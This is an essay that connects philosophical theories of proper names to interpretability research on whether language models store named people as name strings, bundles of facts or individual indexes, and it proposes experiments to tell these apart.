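# Do language models represent named people as individuals or as bundles of facts?

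## Theories of names and the inside of a language model

A language model is a program that uses the text so far to estimate which piece of text comes next. Given the words "Kurt Gödel was born in", a model that has learned enough continues with "Brünn" or "Brno", the German and Czech names of the city where the logician was born (Brewer, 2024). The model computes long lists of numbers to get from the name to the city. Researchers can read and change these numbers, but it is harder to tell what they represent. They may represent a particular man, about whom the model has various facts. They may represent only the facts, such as logician, Vienna, incompleteness theorem and Brünn. Or the model may only have registered a spelling and learned what tends to follow it.

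If the facts are right and the name belongs to one famous person, the output is "Brünn" under each of these possibilities, so we can't tell them apart by the output. Philosophers of language spent much of the twentieth century on the same question about human speakers, and they produced cases in which the facts a speaker associates with a name don't match the person it names.

### Names as descriptions

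On the commonsense view, which philosophers credit to John Stuart Mill, a name contributes to a sentence only the person or thing it names (its bearer, or referent). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names* (2008) sets out the standard difficulty, which the German logician Gottlob Frege raised in 1892. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus. If each expression contributed only Venus, "the morning star is the evening star" would have the same content as "the morning star is the morning star". Yet someone can learn some astronomy from the first sentence and nothing from the second. The difficulty is greater with reports of belief. Homer presumably believed that the morning star was the morning star, but not that it was the evening star.

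Frege answered that an expression has a sense as well as a referent. The sense is a way of presenting the object, and Venus can be presented in at least two ways. He used senses to explain why a rational person can accept one sentence about the planet and reject another. He also held that the sense determines the referent, so that what a speaker grasps in understanding a name settles which object the name is about. Later critics attacked this second claim.

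Frege left the notion of sense rather obscure. Bertrand Russell offered something more definite, the definite description: a phrase that picks someone out by what is true of them, such as "the author of *Emma*". On Russell's analysis, to say that the author of *Emma* was born in Hampshire is to say that someone wrote *Emma*, that nobody else did, and that this person was born in Hampshire. He treated ordinary names as descriptions in disguise. Goodman and Genone, in *Mental Files and Singular Thought*, show what hangs on this with a pair of contents that happen to concern a birthplace too:

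∃x [44th-President(x) & ∀y (44th-President(y) → x = y) & born-in-America(x)]

born-in-America(Barack Obama)

The sentence about the 44th president and the sentence about Obama are both true because of the same man. But the first is about whoever fits the description, so if someone else had been the 44th president, it would have been about that person. The second is about Obama himself. "Kurt Gödel was born in Brünn" can be read in either way, and the question is roughly which reading the model's internal state resembles.

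A single description per name was never very plausible. Why should "Aristotle" mean "the teacher of Alexander the Great" and not "the most famous pupil of Plato"? Most people who have names have done nothing famous at all. John Searle and P. F. Strawson, writing in 1958 and 1959, therefore replaced the one description with a cluster. The American philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, stated their theory more exactly than they had, in order to refute it. Take all the properties that a speaker believes to hold of X. The speaker believes that some of them, alone or together, single out one individual. Give each property φᵢ a weight wᵢ, and let every object y collect the weights of the properties it really has:

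score(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ · [y has φᵢ]

"X" refers to the one object that has most of the weighted properties, or to nothing if no single object does. A speaker can therefore be wrong about some of the facts and still refer successfully.

Kripke distinguished two things a cluster might do. It might give the meaning of a name, or it might only fix the name's referent. He thought the first view clearly false, since Aristotle could have stayed out of philosophy and teaching altogether, and people who describe that possibility are still talking about Aristotle. Kripke called a name a rigid designator, meaning that it keeps the same referent when speakers consider how things might have gone. Refuting the second, weaker view took a different kind of case, because a name whose referent was initially fixed by a cluster could still refer to that person whatever they might have done.

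### When the facts fit someone else

Suppose an ordinary speaker has heard only one thing about Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no workable set of axioms yields every truth about the whole numbers). Suppose also that a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and has been credited with the theorem ever since. On the cluster theory, the speaker has been referring to Schmidt all along when saying "Gödel", because proving the theorem is the only property of any weight in the speaker's cluster, and only Schmidt has it. The speaker's remark that Gödel was born in Brünn would then be false if Schmidt came from Linz.

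Kripke's judgement is that this is simply wrong. The speaker is talking about Gödel and has a false belief about him.

Defenders of descriptions can look for a safer one, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the theorem". Kripke has two replies. The first uses the axioms for the whole numbers that bear Giuseppe Peano's name, which Kripke had heard came from Richard Dedekind. If the public came to credit Dedekind while one speaker kept repeating the old story, that speaker would still refer to Peano, even though the man to whom people commonly attribute the axioms would be Dedekind. The second reply is that the new description is circular. People can attribute a theorem to Gödel only if they can already refer to him, so the attribution cannot make the reference possible.

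The Schmidt story rests on a judgment about an invented situation, and not everyone has accepted that judgment. *What Kripke Should have Said* (Stanley, 2008) discusses a then recent paper that challenged it, though it also describes the example as one of many that Kripke gave. Kripke himself reports a partial objection. Someone who remarks that Gödel relied on a diagonal argument at a certain step may seem to mean whoever wrote the proof. Kripke answers that the speaker is interested in the author, but the name still refers to Gödel, and the speaker would withdraw the remark on learning the truth. Real cases seem more persuasive. Kripke often heard people say that Einstein's great achievement was inventing the atomic bomb. They were still talking about Einstein, not some other person who did invent it, and they were wrong about him.

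In the Schmidt case the speaker's information fits the wrong man, while in Kripke's Feynman example it fits no one in particular. Asked who Richard Feynman is, a person in the street says he is a physicist or something, which is true of thousands of people. That person could not tell Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another leading physicist of the time, and may not even think the answer singles anyone out. On the cluster theory the name then refers to no one, but Kripke holds that the speaker still refers to Feynman. Speakers who seem better informed often have a similar problem, since many who identify Einstein as the discoverer of relativity can say of relativity only that it is Einstein's theory.

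If Kripke is right, the beliefs someone associates with a name are poor evidence of whom they mean. Those beliefs can be few or mostly false, and the name can still refer to the right person. For the same reason, counting the true statements a language model produces about Gödel would be a poor test of whether it refers to him.

### Causal chains and mental files

In Kripke's picture, the speaker is connected to Feynman by a chain of people who passed the name along, rather than by the speaker's information about him. The chain begins with a first naming, which Kripke calls a baptism. Parents name a child and talk about him to friends, the friends talk to others, and the name eventually reaches someone who has never met the man and cannot remember where the name came from. Each person who picks up the name must intend to use it for the same individual as the person they got it from. In Kripke's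 example of a break in the chain, someone hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark. Reference depends on the chain's actual history, not on the speaker's memory of it. Someone who learned "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator still refers to the orator, even if he later believes that he got the name from an acquaintance who used it for a German spy.

On this account, a baptism occasionally uses a description to pick out what is being named. Kripke gives the example of Neptune, supposing that the astronomer Leverrier named it before anyone had seen it, as the planet responsible for certain disturbances in the orbits of other planets. Similarly, the London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed the murders. Later speakers can pick up such a name without learning the description.

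Kripke declined to call his account of names a theory, and it has real gaps. A chain probably runs from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, yet children who use the name are probably not talking about him. If a teacher makes up the name "George Smith" and tells a class that George Smith squared the circle, the pupils have perhaps not acquired a false belief about the teacher's neighbour, who happens to have that name. The account also assumes that speakers intend to refer to the same person as whoever they got the name from, which makes it awkward to apply to a machine. There is a separate dispute about whether any such chain extends through training text to the words a model prints.

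A chain explains how a name reaches a speaker, but not what the speaker then has in mind. For that, many philosophers use the idea of a mental file, a store of information that is about whatever it is suitably connected to, not whatever fits its contents. Goodman (2024), in *Mental Files*, traces the idea to the early 1970s. In Strawson's version, a mind works like a stock of cards, one for each individual. An ordinary piece of news about Caesar goes onto the Caesar card. When the thinker learns that the morning star is the evening star, they take out two cards, copy everything onto a new one that bears both names, and throw the old pair away. This neatly solves Frege's puzzle by treating learning an identity as a change in how the information is organised rather than a new entry on a card.

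Files also explain an everyday kind of inference. Goodman takes an example from Kent Bach, who remembers that Dick Holloway was in his class at primary school and that Dick Holloway thought the largest number was infinity twelve. Bach can conclude that someone in his class thought so, but only if both memories are about the same boy. If the mind stored that fact as another belief, "a is the same person as b", it would need something further to establish that the a in this belief is the a in the memory, and so on without end. At some point, the way the memories are stored has to link them to the same person, and keeping both in one file is one way to do this.

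On the influential account of the French philosopher François Recanati, an "acquaintance relation" fixes a file's referent. This is a channel through which the thinker gets information from the object, such as seeing it, remembering it, or hearing about it from others. The file's contents don't determine its referent. A file that opened when someone first heard of Gödel is about Gödel because its information came from him, however indirectly, even if every entry is mistaken. The thinker can also delete entries one by one and still have the same file about the same man. In the Schmidt story, the speaker has a Gödel file with one false entry.

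Some criticisms of the file picture bear on what we should expect to find in a network. Goodman notes in her survey that it is odd to put beliefs inside files. The belief that Holloway lived near Bach would have to go in Holloway's file, in Bach's, or in both, and each option is a claim about how minds work for which nobody has offered much evidence. She and Gray prefer to speak of mental filing without mental files. Strawson himself had offered an alternative without containers, a map on which each individual is a dot and each fact is a line leading from it. If the map is adequate, a model could have everything that matters about a file without storing the facts about a person in one region, as long as those facts all connect to a shared point.

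A more important warning comes from Goodman's own earlier work, where she argued that, for some files, a privileged description among their contents could fix what they refer to. If so, evidence that a model organises information in a file-like way does not settle what fixes the referent of that information.

### What a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, describes the common core. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the ones before it:

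P(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A language model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. It might write "Kurt Gödel" as four tokens, such as "Kurt", " G", "öd" and "el".

Each token first becomes a vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. A few dozen layers then revise it in the light of the surrounding text, so that "play" in "the children play" ends up with a different vector from "play" in "theatrical play". Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, a workshop talk that puts Frege's questions to these systems, explains where the revising happens. At every token position the model keeps one vector, typically about 4,000 numbers long, called the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it. No layer erases what came before, so the vector is a running sum:

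new h = h + attention(h and earlier positions) + MLP(h)

(In most models the MLP block reads the sum after attention has contributed, which the one-line version leaves out.)

Attention moves information between positions, and in models that generate text it does so only from earlier positions to later ones. The final token of the name, "el" in the illustration, is therefore the first place where the model has the whole name to work with, and researchers find that much of its information about the person gathers there. Researchers usually call this the last subject token. When the subject is a person, it is the last token of the name, or last name token for short. The vector at that position is the same whether the sentence continues "was born in" or "proved that", because later words cannot affect it. So the model computes whatever it does there about Gödel before the text has made clear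 which fact will be needed. It predicts "Brünn" later, at the word "in", so the relevant information has to move there.

The MLP, or feed-forward, block works on one position at a time. It consists of many small units, the MLP neurons. Neuron i has a pattern kᵢ that it matches against the incoming vector and an output vector vᵢ that it writes back:

MLP(h) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · h) vᵢ

Here σ is a function that keeps the neuron's output near zero unless the match is good. (Many recent models multiply two such matches together, which changes the arithmetic but leaves the idea much the same.) A model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers set by training, has roughly ten thousand of these neurons in each of about thirty layers. One of them might respond to Gödel's name and produce an output that later layers turn into facts about him. Experiments on neurons require access to a model's parameters, so most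 of this research uses open models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal states. The researcher collects the vector h at the last token of each name for a few thousand people, labels each person as a scientist or not, and looks for a direction v such that the projection of h onto v separates the groups. If the probe then sorts new names correctly, the states contain the information. Paperno cautions that this shows only that a flat boundary can separate the two groups of states, not that the model uses the information. The information may be a by-product of some other computation. It also need not come from knowledge of the person. A probe for nationality could do quite well on "Gödel" from the umlaut alone.

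To find out whether a model uses the information in its internal states, researchers have to change those states. In activation patching, they run the model on one text, copy an internal state, and paste it into a run on another. For example, they might copy the vector at the last name token of "Kurt Gödel was born in" into the corresponding place in "Alan Turing was born in". If the answer changes from London to Brünn, the vector at that layer carried enough information to change it. This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives, but it mostly shows where the information is. The copied vector includes traces of the spelling, the facts, and any marker for the individual that may exist. To separate these, researchers need pairs of texts that differ in only one of them.

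In ablation, the researcher silences a neuron, or replaces its output with an average, and checks what the model can no longer do. If the model can no longer give Gödel's birthplace but can still give everyone else's, the neuron was contributing to that answer. A null result is hard to interpret because other components may supply the same information, and so is a very large effect, because the intervention may have damaged the computation in general. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the state, h + αv, and checks whether the output shifts as predicted. This needs a control because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. Paperno requires that a random direction of the same length should not produce the same effect.

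Paperno, Yingjin Song and Albert Gatt asked three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which take images as well as text, whether one coloured shape was to the left or right of another. In some pairs of trials the shapes changed places and the question stayed the same, while in others the picture stayed the same and the question swapped the two shapes. Both changes reverse the correct answer, but only the first moves the shapes. The researchers averaged out what was specific to each colour and shape to isolate a direction in the models' activations that represents position. Adding it at the words that name the shapes, with picture and text unchanged, flipped the model's spatial judgement in up to 75 to 94 percent of cases, and random directions had far less effect. A different direction tracked which shape the question was about. Paperno draws on Frege's distinction between sense and reference,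 and interprets the position direction as belonging to reference and the other as a component of sense.

The separation is impressive, but the interpretation goes slightly beyond the result. Being on the left is another fact about the red circle, and a description could include it as easily as the colour. An internal element that represented the circle itself would have to stay the same when the circle moved.

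## Three accounts of what a model has for a named person, and what each predicts

By the same standard, a model represents a person as an individual only if something in it stays the same when the facts about that person change. A model could lack any such thing and still answer most questions correctly, and it could lack it in two different ways. This gives three accounts of what a model has when it reads a name. The division is this report's way of sorting out what the experiments can show, and researchers don't generally frame their experiments as a choice between the three.

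On the name-string account, the model's state tracks the written name, regardless of who has it. The state for "Kurt Gödel" leads the model to produce "Brünn" because "Brünn" tended to follow that string in training. If two men had that name, the model would have one state for both, and it could respond to the name with anything it had learned about either man.

On the fact-bundle account, the state consists only of the facts associated with the name. The spelling serves only to retrieve those facts, such as logician, Vienna and Brünn. Two people with exactly the same facts would produce the same state, and if all of someone's facts changed, none of the old state would remain.

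On the person-index account, the model has an internal element that stands for one individual. Facts about that individual are attached to the element, which can stay the same when the facts change. To count as an index, the element must appear again when a text refers to the same individual by another name, and two individuals must have different elements even if the model has the same facts about both.

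The fact-bundle account resembles the cluster theory of names, and the person-index account resembles Strawson's map, which has a dot for each individual. But the fact-bundle and person-index accounts concern only what is in the model, not what makes a name refer to someone.

### Mixtures

A model could also have something of all three. The residual stream is a running sum, so the vector at the last name token might look like this:

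h = n + f + p

Here n depends only on the spelling, f is a sum of vectors for the person's facts, and p is the index. Each pure account sets two of the terms to zero. Suppose the three parts are roughly at right angles to one another and have squared lengths N, F and P. The similarity between the states for two mentions (the cosine of the angle between them) is then

similarity = (N · [same name] + F · share of facts in common + P · [same person]) / (N + F + P)

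where a bracket counts as 1 if what it contains is true and as 0 otherwise. Real models are unlikely to be this tidy, but the formula shows why a partial resemblance between two states settles very little. Many different mixtures could produce it.

The mix of name, facts and index can also change from layer to layer. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) found that mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at layer 0 of Llama-2 7B but separate by layer 8. The name-string account fits layer 0 but not layer 8, where either different facts or different indexes could separate the two places. The mix might also differ from person to person, if a model had an index for Einstein but only a few loose facts for a minor physicist.

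### Four tests

The accounts disagree about four kinds of case.

| Test | Name-string account | Fact-bundle account | Person-index account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, different people | One state for both, so their facts mix | Separate states as far as the surrounding text brings in different facts | Separate elements, once the text shows which person it concerns |
| Same person, different names | Separate states; a new fact learned under one name does not carry over | Similar states as far as the facts learned under each name agree | One shared element; a new fact carries over |
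| Same description, different people | Separate states only if the names differ | One state | Separate elements, whatever the names |
| Same person, changed facts | Same state, followed by new answers | The state changes with the facts, in the end completely | The element stays and the facts attached to it change |

No single row separates all three accounts. For example, the name-string and person-index accounts both predict a stable state when a person's facts change, and only a test with namesakes or aliases can tell them apart.

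The prediction about aliases also depends on whether the model has learned that the two names refer to the same person, which training does not guarantee. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained models of 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters on English text in up to eight vocabularies, which were identical except that each had its own tokens. An ideal learner would treat them as one language in several scripts. The models mostly learned each one from scratch, and with eight vocabularies a model of 42 million parameters needed about five times as many training steps to reach a given level of accuracy. When Howe and Wingate added passages that appeared in two vocabularies side by side, the models learned to translate almost perfectly, but in most settings this did almost nothing to merge what they had learned in each vocabulary.

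These models are like a thinker who has read that the morning star is the evening star but still keeps what Strawson would picture as two cards, one for each name, instead of merging them. The models are small, and a result about a whole vocabulary may not hold for a single name. Still, if a model has separate states for two aliases, it may have two indexes for one person rather than none.

### The confound in training text

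Two mentions of people in a text can match or differ in the person, the name and the accompanying facts, which gives eight combinations. In ordinary text, the great majority of pairs match in all three or in none, and the accounts make the same predictions in both cases.

Different people can share a name, and one person can have several. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) took 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and counted an average of 4.6 entries for each. (These pages list only ambiguous names, so the average is no guide to names in general.) But people who share a name also have different biographies, so if a model's states for them differ, the difference could come from the people or from the biographies. Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens are one person with one biography, so similar states for the two names may reflect the person or the facts. Natural cases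 therefore help to separate the name from everything else, but they do little to separate the person from the facts.

Researchers who write their own training text could separate a name's spelling, the person and the facts about them, but the standard data sets keep the three linked. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and an independently drawn birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted the same data and kept the unique names. Unique names suited both studies, which examined how models store and recall facts, but they also tie the spelling "Anya Briar Forger", one of Allen-Zhu and Li's inventions, to a single person and a single set of facts.

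Real names have a version of this problem too. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), a search for single neurons that respond to particular entities, gives a layer and a neuron for each of 48 "person" entries. These include Barack Obama and Bertrand Russell, but also David, Jacob, Paul and Peter, presumably the biblical figures. A neuron that responds to "Paul" may be responding to a very common name rather than to one person.

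The ambiguity can remain even in a model small enough to understand completely. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 random facts each. When training could adjust the subjects' input vectors, each vector became approximately a sum of vectors for that subject's facts, and the MLP learned to select the one needed to answer the question. This matches the fact-bundle account. In a second set of models, the researchers froze the input vectors at random values. Those models could also learn all the facts, but with 16 facts per subject they needed vectors of at least 512 numbers instead of 128. Because a subject's frozen vector contained no information about its facts, the rest of the network had to store them.

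The random vector in this experiment seems much like a person index, since it is an arbitrary tag with facts attached to it. But each subject was a single token, so the vector was equally the model's copy of the name.

The two kinds of model give the same answers at full accuracy but make different mistakes when their vectors are too short. At about 57 percent accuracy, 84 percent of the first kind's errors were some other fact about the right subject, compared with 39 percent of the second kind's. Ravfogel and colleagues leave looking for this pattern in pretrained models to later work.

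### The fact nobody listed

A researcher could try to isolate an index by finding the directions in a state that encode occupation, nationality, birthplace and so on, removing them, and training a probe to identify the person from what remains. If the probe succeeds, something other than those facts identifies the person. That could be an index, or it could be a fact the researcher didn't think to list.

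The models that store bundles are a good example, because no two subjects in that experiment share a value for any relation. Suppose a researcher knew about only fifteen of the sixteen relations and removed those fifteen facts from each subject's vector. A probe could in principle still identify each of the 4,096 subjects from the sixteenth fact, even though the vectors had never contained anything but facts.

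More realistic facts are nearly as revealing. Allen-Zhu and Li's birth dates have 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 possible values for 100,000 people, so each person shares a birth date with about one and a half others on average. Their other independent attributes have at least 100 values each. Combining the birth date with any one of these reduces the expected number of other people who match to 0.015 or less, so almost everyone would still be identifiable if all their other facts were removed. Real people have far more than six facts about them, and nobody has the full list.

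Models can infer an identity from facts without much help. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between a city, labelled only "City" and a number, and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city the label stood for, the model named the right one 56 percent of the time on average. *SynthWorlds* (2025) puts fictional names into pages of real facts. To guard against the same kind of inference, it uses a prompt that tells a model to act as a "master detective" and work out the original subject from the dates, events and relationships that remain.

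A failed probe would not be decisive either. If an index lay partly along the directions that encode the facts, removing the facts would damage the index too. Holding all the facts constant is safer than subtracting them, but it requires inventing people who share the same facts.

### Two women called Anna Weber

In a constructed example, two women are both called Anna Weber. One is a chemist from Graz and the other is a cellist from Lyon. Each has ten facts, none shared, about things that can change during a life, such as home, job, employer and spouse. The training texts call the women Anna Weber (1) and Anna Weber (2). For now, the numbers only show which woman is which and do not count as part of the name.

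At the start, both women have the chemist's ten facts. The experimenter replaces Anna Weber (2)'s facts with the cellist's one at a time and trains a separate model at each stage, from no facts replaced to all ten, which makes eleven models. The experimenter then trains each model on one more fact, that Anna Weber (1) has a twin brother, and asks it whether Anna Weber (2) has one.

The name-string account predicts a yes from all eleven models, because the twin brother is now attached to the name. The person-index account predicts a no from all eleven, even the first, where the women are otherwise exactly alike. The fact-bundle account predicts that the answer changes from yes to no as the number of replacements increases. If the state is a sum of ten unrelated vectors of equal length, then after k replacements the two women's states have a similarity of (10 − k)/10. If the model answers yes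 when this similarity is above one half, it answers yes up to the fourth replacement and no from the sixth.

| Facts replaced | Name-string | Fact-bundle (similarity) | Person-index, two women | Person-index, one woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes (1.0) | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes (0.6) | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | tie (0.5) | no | yes |
| 6 | yes | no (0.4) | no | yes |
| 10 | yes | no (0.0) | no | yes |

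The turning point moves if some facts matter more than others, as they do in the cluster theory. If her job counts for as much as four other facts, the answer changes at the fourth replacement if the job is replaced first and at the seventh if it is replaced last.

In the table's last column, the texts state that (1) and (2) are the same woman before and after her life changed. The person-index account now predicts yes throughout. Neither of the other accounts predicts a difference between the two versions, because the name and the ten facts are the same in both.

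A mixed model would give a sloping line. If there are two women, and the name, facts and index contribute equally, the similarity starts at two thirds and falls to one third. The line crosses one half at the fifth replacement, as it would for a pure bundle, so the experimenter would have to measure how strongly each model answers, not only whether it says yes. The line's distance below 1 at the start shows how much the index contributes, and its distance above 0 at the end shows how much the name does.

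### Telling the model that there are two people

A defender of the name-string account could say that the numbers make "Anna Weber (1)" and "Anna Weber (2)" two different names, and a defender of the fact-bundle account could say that being number 1 is an eleventh fact. But the experimenter can't leave the numbers out. If the texts about the two women were word for word the same, the training files would be identical to a set with twice as many copies of the texts about one woman. The model learns only from those files, so no account could predict a difference between the two cases.

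Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, ran something close to the first replacement in the Anna Weber series, but without the numbers. They wrote pairs of biographies for 1,000 invented people, with each pair giving the same name and details except for the university or the employer, and continued training four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on them. They define the two biographies as contradictory accounts of one individual, but the texts could also describe two namesakes with nearly everything in common. The models became uncertain between the two answers in their last few layers, as one would expect on either reading.

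The text therefore has to mark the two women as distinct, and an experimenter can at best prevent any single mark from staying with one of them. Each document could use new labels and tie them to labels in an earlier document, with sentences such as "the woman called R here is the one called A in the previous letter". Only a chain of these sentences would connect a woman with her earlier appearances. If the model then matched the twin brother to the right label, and that label had never occurred in the same document as him, neither the spelling nor the ten facts would explain it. Someone could still insist that "is the same woman as A" is one more fact in the bundle, but the bundle would then contain something that functions as an index, and the disagreement would be mostly about what to call it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because Howe and Wingate's models learned to translate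 between vocabularies without merging them.

### The crossed experiment

The ideal experiment would extend this to a large invented population in which person, name and facts vary independently. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies are a natural starting point. An experimenter would drop the rule that names are unique, give some people several names, give some sets of facts to more than one person, and let some people's facts change partway through. Pairs of descriptions would then cover all eight combinations of same or different person, name and facts. Two combinations that are very rare in real life would be particularly useful: different people who have the same name and all the same facts, and one person who takes a new name and acquires entirely new facts. In the three-part sum, only the index can separate the people in the first case or connect the old and new descriptions of the person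 in the second.

The biographies also need varied wording, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained on a single version of each could recite it but fail to answer questions about it. Training has to last long enough to get past a plateau, because a negative result from that stage would be uninformative. On this plateau, Zucchet and colleagues' models did no better than a model with no knowledge of any particular individual, and its length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

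No known study varies all three factors independently. Yin, Huang and Wan (2023) came closest to varying names and facts independently in *ALCUNA*, which used species instead of people. They invented species by altering the properties of real ones, described the invented species in the prompt, and asked questions that would show whether a model confused them with the originals. Three open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters confused the two more when they shared more properties, while the ChatGPT of the time was almost unaffected. With the properties fixed, the open models did slightly worse when the new name differed from the original by one character than when it was a random string. Both names and facts seem to matter, though these models are old and the relative importance of each may well have changed. The invented species was always distinct from the original, so the third factor never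 varied.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) isolates the effect of the name more cleanly, using places. The researchers taught a model which countries some invented places were in. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers. When trained on 10,000 new facts, the model forgot more old facts the closer its internal states for the new names had been to those for real names before fine-tuning. The new facts were of the same kind in every condition, so this is fairly good evidence that spelling has some effect of its own.

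In an older experiment that removed the names, *Novel Aficionados and Doppelgängers*, Bruera and Herbelot (2021) split 59 novels in half, built a vector for each character in each half from the text around the character's mentions, and tried to match each character's two vectors. They replaced all the variants of a character's name with one label, and in the more advanced models they hid the label too. Every model was worse at matching characters than at matching common nouns. A character does different things in the two halves of a novel, so many of the facts change while the person stays the same, but without the name the experiment can't show whether an index would have helped.

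*Slot Machines* (2026) does the opposite, keeping the names in place and moving the facts. One prompt introduces a tall Alice and a funny Carol, and a second prompt swaps their traits. The researchers copy internal states from one prompt into the other and check which name the model then gives for a trait. This is a small version of the crossing. Because the characters exist only in the prompt, it tests what a model keeps track of while reading, not what it has stored about anyone.

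## From a name to facts: how a model recalls what it has learned about a person

Even without such a crossed experiment, researchers can follow a pretrained model's computation from the name to the answer and look for a step that depends on something besides the spelling and the facts. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the name's last token is " Jordan", and the model has to predict "basketball" after "of".

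### One prompt, step by step

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out most of the standard account using two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used about 1,200 prompts for each model and kept only those it completed correctly, so the account describes successful recall.

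The position of " Jordan" initially contains nothing about "Michael", but attention in the early layers brings that information in. The MLP blocks then add material related to the whole name. To see what the blocks had added, Geva and colleagues took states from earlier layers and applied the model's own final step, which turns a state into word probabilities. At layer 22 of 28 in GPT-J, the state for Joe Montana, an American football player, gave high scores to "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The researchers then measured what share of the 50 top-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last name token, this share rose to nearly half in the upper layers, well above other positions. It fell by about 88 percent when they cancelled the output of ten consecutive early MLP blocks in GPT-2. Cancelling attention instead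 reduced it by less than 30 percent.

GPT-2's state for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, favoured "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". So if the state is a bundle, it includes loose associations as well as facts about him.

Meanwhile, information from the words "plays the sport of" has to reach the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from that position to different parts of the prompt. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words at earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. This suggests that the final position receives information about the question before it receives information about Jordan.

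Attention also does much of the selecting. For 68 percent of the prompts, at least one attention block in GPT-2 added a vector at the final position whose top word was the eventual answer. In the state at the last name token, the same word ranked about 1,000th on average. When the researchers gave later attention blocks an early version of the name's states, from before the MLP blocks had updated them, attention extracted the answer up to 50 percent less often, so the later layers evidently use more than the name's tokens.

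### Michael Jordan and Michael Duncan

In the *Fact Finding* posts (2023), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain exactly how MLP blocks map an athlete's name to a sport. They used athletes whose first name and surname are one token each. In the model they studied, the input to layer 2 at the surname token was roughly the sum of the vectors for the first name and surname. Five MLP blocks then turned this sum into American football, baseball or basketball, with 86 percent accuracy on a filtered set of names.

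A sum is an awkward place to start. If a unit's score for a name is just a number for the first name plus a number for the surname, then

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

Jordan and Duncan both played basketball. If both score above the threshold for "basketball", at least one of the two names on the right must too, even if no such player exists. The MLP blocks therefore have to respond to the combination of tokens.

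The team found evidence against the simplest way a model could recall these facts, which would be to have neurons that each detect one athlete's full name and output everything the model has learned about that athlete. They chose nine facts about Michael Jordan, silenced neurons one at a time, and measured the effect on each fact. A neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another. The only pair of facts with even a moderate correlation was the year a professional team drafted him and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

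The team's other hypothesis was that early blocks give each combination of tokens its own vector, nearly unrelated to the others, and that later blocks use this vector to look up facts. They call the vector a hash. Like the random vectors that Ravfogel and colleagues froze in their small transformers, a hash would represent only the spelling of a name, so two men called Michael Jordan would get the same one.

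The evidence supports at most a loose version of this. The MLP outputs went 60 to 70 percent of the way towards losing the additive structure in the equation above. However, a pure hash would work the same way for famous and unfamiliar names, and known names produced larger MLP outputs even in the early layers. A probe's accuracy at reading the sport also rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Any tag the model makes seems to build up together with the facts, so an experimenter could not isolate the tag at any layer. The team thinks it mostly failed at the ambitious version of its goal.

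### What newer models changed

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a broadly similar sequence in newer models, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Attention in early layers merges the name into its last token, and attention in later layers moves the attributes to the end of the prompt.

The roles of MLP blocks and attention in recalling facts seem to vary between models more than the 2023 work suggested. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP blocks are important in GPT-type models but finds that facts are more concentrated in attention in Qwen-type models. The path information takes from the name to the answer also varies. In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the states at a name halfway through the model's layers and then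 blocked attention from the answer positions to the name. Only 3 to 15 percent of the benefit of the change remained in Qwen and Llama models, but more than half remained in Gemma, so some of the information there must have travelled through other positions in the prompt.

An index could exist under any of these arrangements, but a researcher who looked only in the MLP blocks, or only at the last name token, might miss it in some models.

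### When facts become readable at the name

Models don't always gather facts about a person at the name, and none of this explains why they sometimes do. Allen-Zhu and Li could study this with their invented biographies because they controlled the training text. They trained probes on the last layer of a small, 124-million-parameter model at six positions in each biography, one just before each attribute.

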